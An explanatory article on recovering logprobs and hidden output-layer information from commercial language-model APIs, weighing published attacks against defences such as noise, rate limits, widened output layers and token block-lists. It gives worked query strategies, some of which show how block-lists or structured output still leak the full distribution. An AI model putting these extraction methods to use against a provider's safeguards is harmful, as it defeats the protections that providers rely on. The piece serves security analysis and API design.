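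Google has used a cruder limit, a daily maximum on requests with logprobs. A user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached it after three calls to a Gemini 1.5 model. A limit that low prevents both recovery and ordinary use.

Noise has to be large to be effective, because a user can average out noise that changes with each query. Noise that the provider fixes for each prompt does not average out, but if the provider adds it before choosing a token, the noisy distribution is the one the model uses. Carlini and colleagues also suggest that providers watch for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of queries with one prompt and different biases, but warn that attackers have often evaded such detectors.

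Changing the output layer can stop callers from using a basis as a shortcut, but they can still recover each token's probability individually. One of Carlini and colleagues' designs adds a nonlinear layer that is wider than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last matrix would have more than 10 billion entries, compared with about 410 million for a hidden size of 4,096. Another design needs fewer extra parameters. It adds columns to the softmax matrix and multiplies them by small random numbers. This made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024 instead of 768, with little effect on its predictions.

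Finlayson and colleagues instead point to models without a softmax bottleneck, including some that predict single bytes. A byte has only 256 possible values, fewer than the hidden size of most models, so the outputs reveal no lower-dimensional space. But having so few values also makes the full output easier to recover. If an API returns 20 logprobs per query after applying the logit bias, the reference-token method could read all 256 values in 14 queries.

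### Whether a block-list is enough

A block-list lets users ban tokens but not raise their logits. Carlini and colleagues write that a block-list "would still prevent our attack". Whether it prevents recovery of the full distribution depends on whether the API computes logprobs before or after it applies the bans, and on how many tokens a user can ban.

If the API computes logprobs after applying the bans and accepts a list of any length, the user can ban every token except the reference token and k − 1 others, and the API returns exactly those k. In the toy model with k = 2, banning "midnight", "hill" and "Tuesday" returns "time" at −0.001 and "of" at −7.001, which gives the correct difference of −7. This is equivalent to the reference-token method with an infinite bias. The block-list offers no protection, because the attack takes the same number of queries and is just as precise.

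If a user can ban only 300 tokens, repeated exclusion ends after 300 + k of them. That is too few for a full output or an output basis. But the user can still measure any token by banning it alone, which raises the probability of the most likely token slightly:

$$p_t = 1 - e^{\,y_{\text{top}} - y'_{\text{top}}}$$

Banning a token is equivalent to using Carlini and colleagues' method for a bias of −1 with an infinitely negative bias instead. Banning "midnight" raises the logprob of "time" from −0.186 to −0.067, which means "midnight" had a probability of 0.112 before the ban. The increase is only 1.6 times what a bias of −1 would produce, so the probabilities of very rare tokens still can't be recovered.

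If the API computes logprobs before applying the bans, the bans affect only the generated text. At temperature zero, banning each token as it appears reveals the tokens' ranking but not their probabilities. At temperature 1, the user can estimate probabilities by counting samples. With "time", "midnight" and "hill" banned, "of" appears once in 21 responses instead of once in 1,300, so estimating its probability to within 10% takes about 2,000 samples instead of 130,000. A block-list therefore protects the full distribution only if it is short and the API computes logprobs before applying it.

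### Recovery without a logit bias

Finlayson and colleagues stated in 2024 that no known method works without a logit bias, and this still appears to be true. Nazir and colleagues (2025) and Chen and Gong (2026) both use a logit bias, and the 2026 work on token rankings recovers only a coarse approximation of the softmax matrix. These are only a few papers, and none proves that recovery without a logit bias is impossible.

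Carlini and colleagues suggest that the top-k sampling setting, like temperature, could leak logits. This setting restricts sampling to the k most likely tokens, so it can help a user compare those tokens but gives no information about the rest. OpenAI and Google both offer frequency and presence penalties, which change logits only for tokens already in the text.

Structured output may be a better substitute. OpenAI lets users supply a schema or grammar that the response has to follow, which works like a temporary block-list. If a grammar allowed only "Tuesday" and "of", a user could estimate the ratio of their probabilities by counting how often each appeared. By comparing tokens of similar probability in pairs, the user could work down to very rare ones. This might fail if the service shows the grammar to the model, because that would change the distribution the user is trying to measure.

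### Whether providers should restrict access

Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, treat recovery as a security problem. Before publishing, they made sure the affected companies had defences in place, and they urge developers to consider how small features of an API affect its security. They concede that learning a model's last layer has no immediate practical consequences, but they worry that later attacks could build on it.

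Finlayson and colleagues, university researchers, argue that providers should consider keeping the access that permits recovery. Full outputs let customers detect unannounced changes to a model, and let outsiders check whether a company is selling an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. They consider the harm small because knowing the hidden size does not give a competitor the model's parameters, and people could already copy models or reconstruct hidden prompts by other means.

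The last point is the weakest, because a provider has more reason to worry about hidden prompts when each full output takes a few hundred queries than when it takes hundreds of thousands. The case for auditing also has limits. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest company could retrain a stolen model slightly to avoid a match, and some audits need only generated text or a few logprobs.

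Raw top-20 logprobs are a reasonable compromise because they make full recovery expensive but still let customers check whether the model has changed by regularly sending a fixed prompt. OpenAI's and Google's newest reasoning models return no logprobs, so their customers can no longer run this check either.
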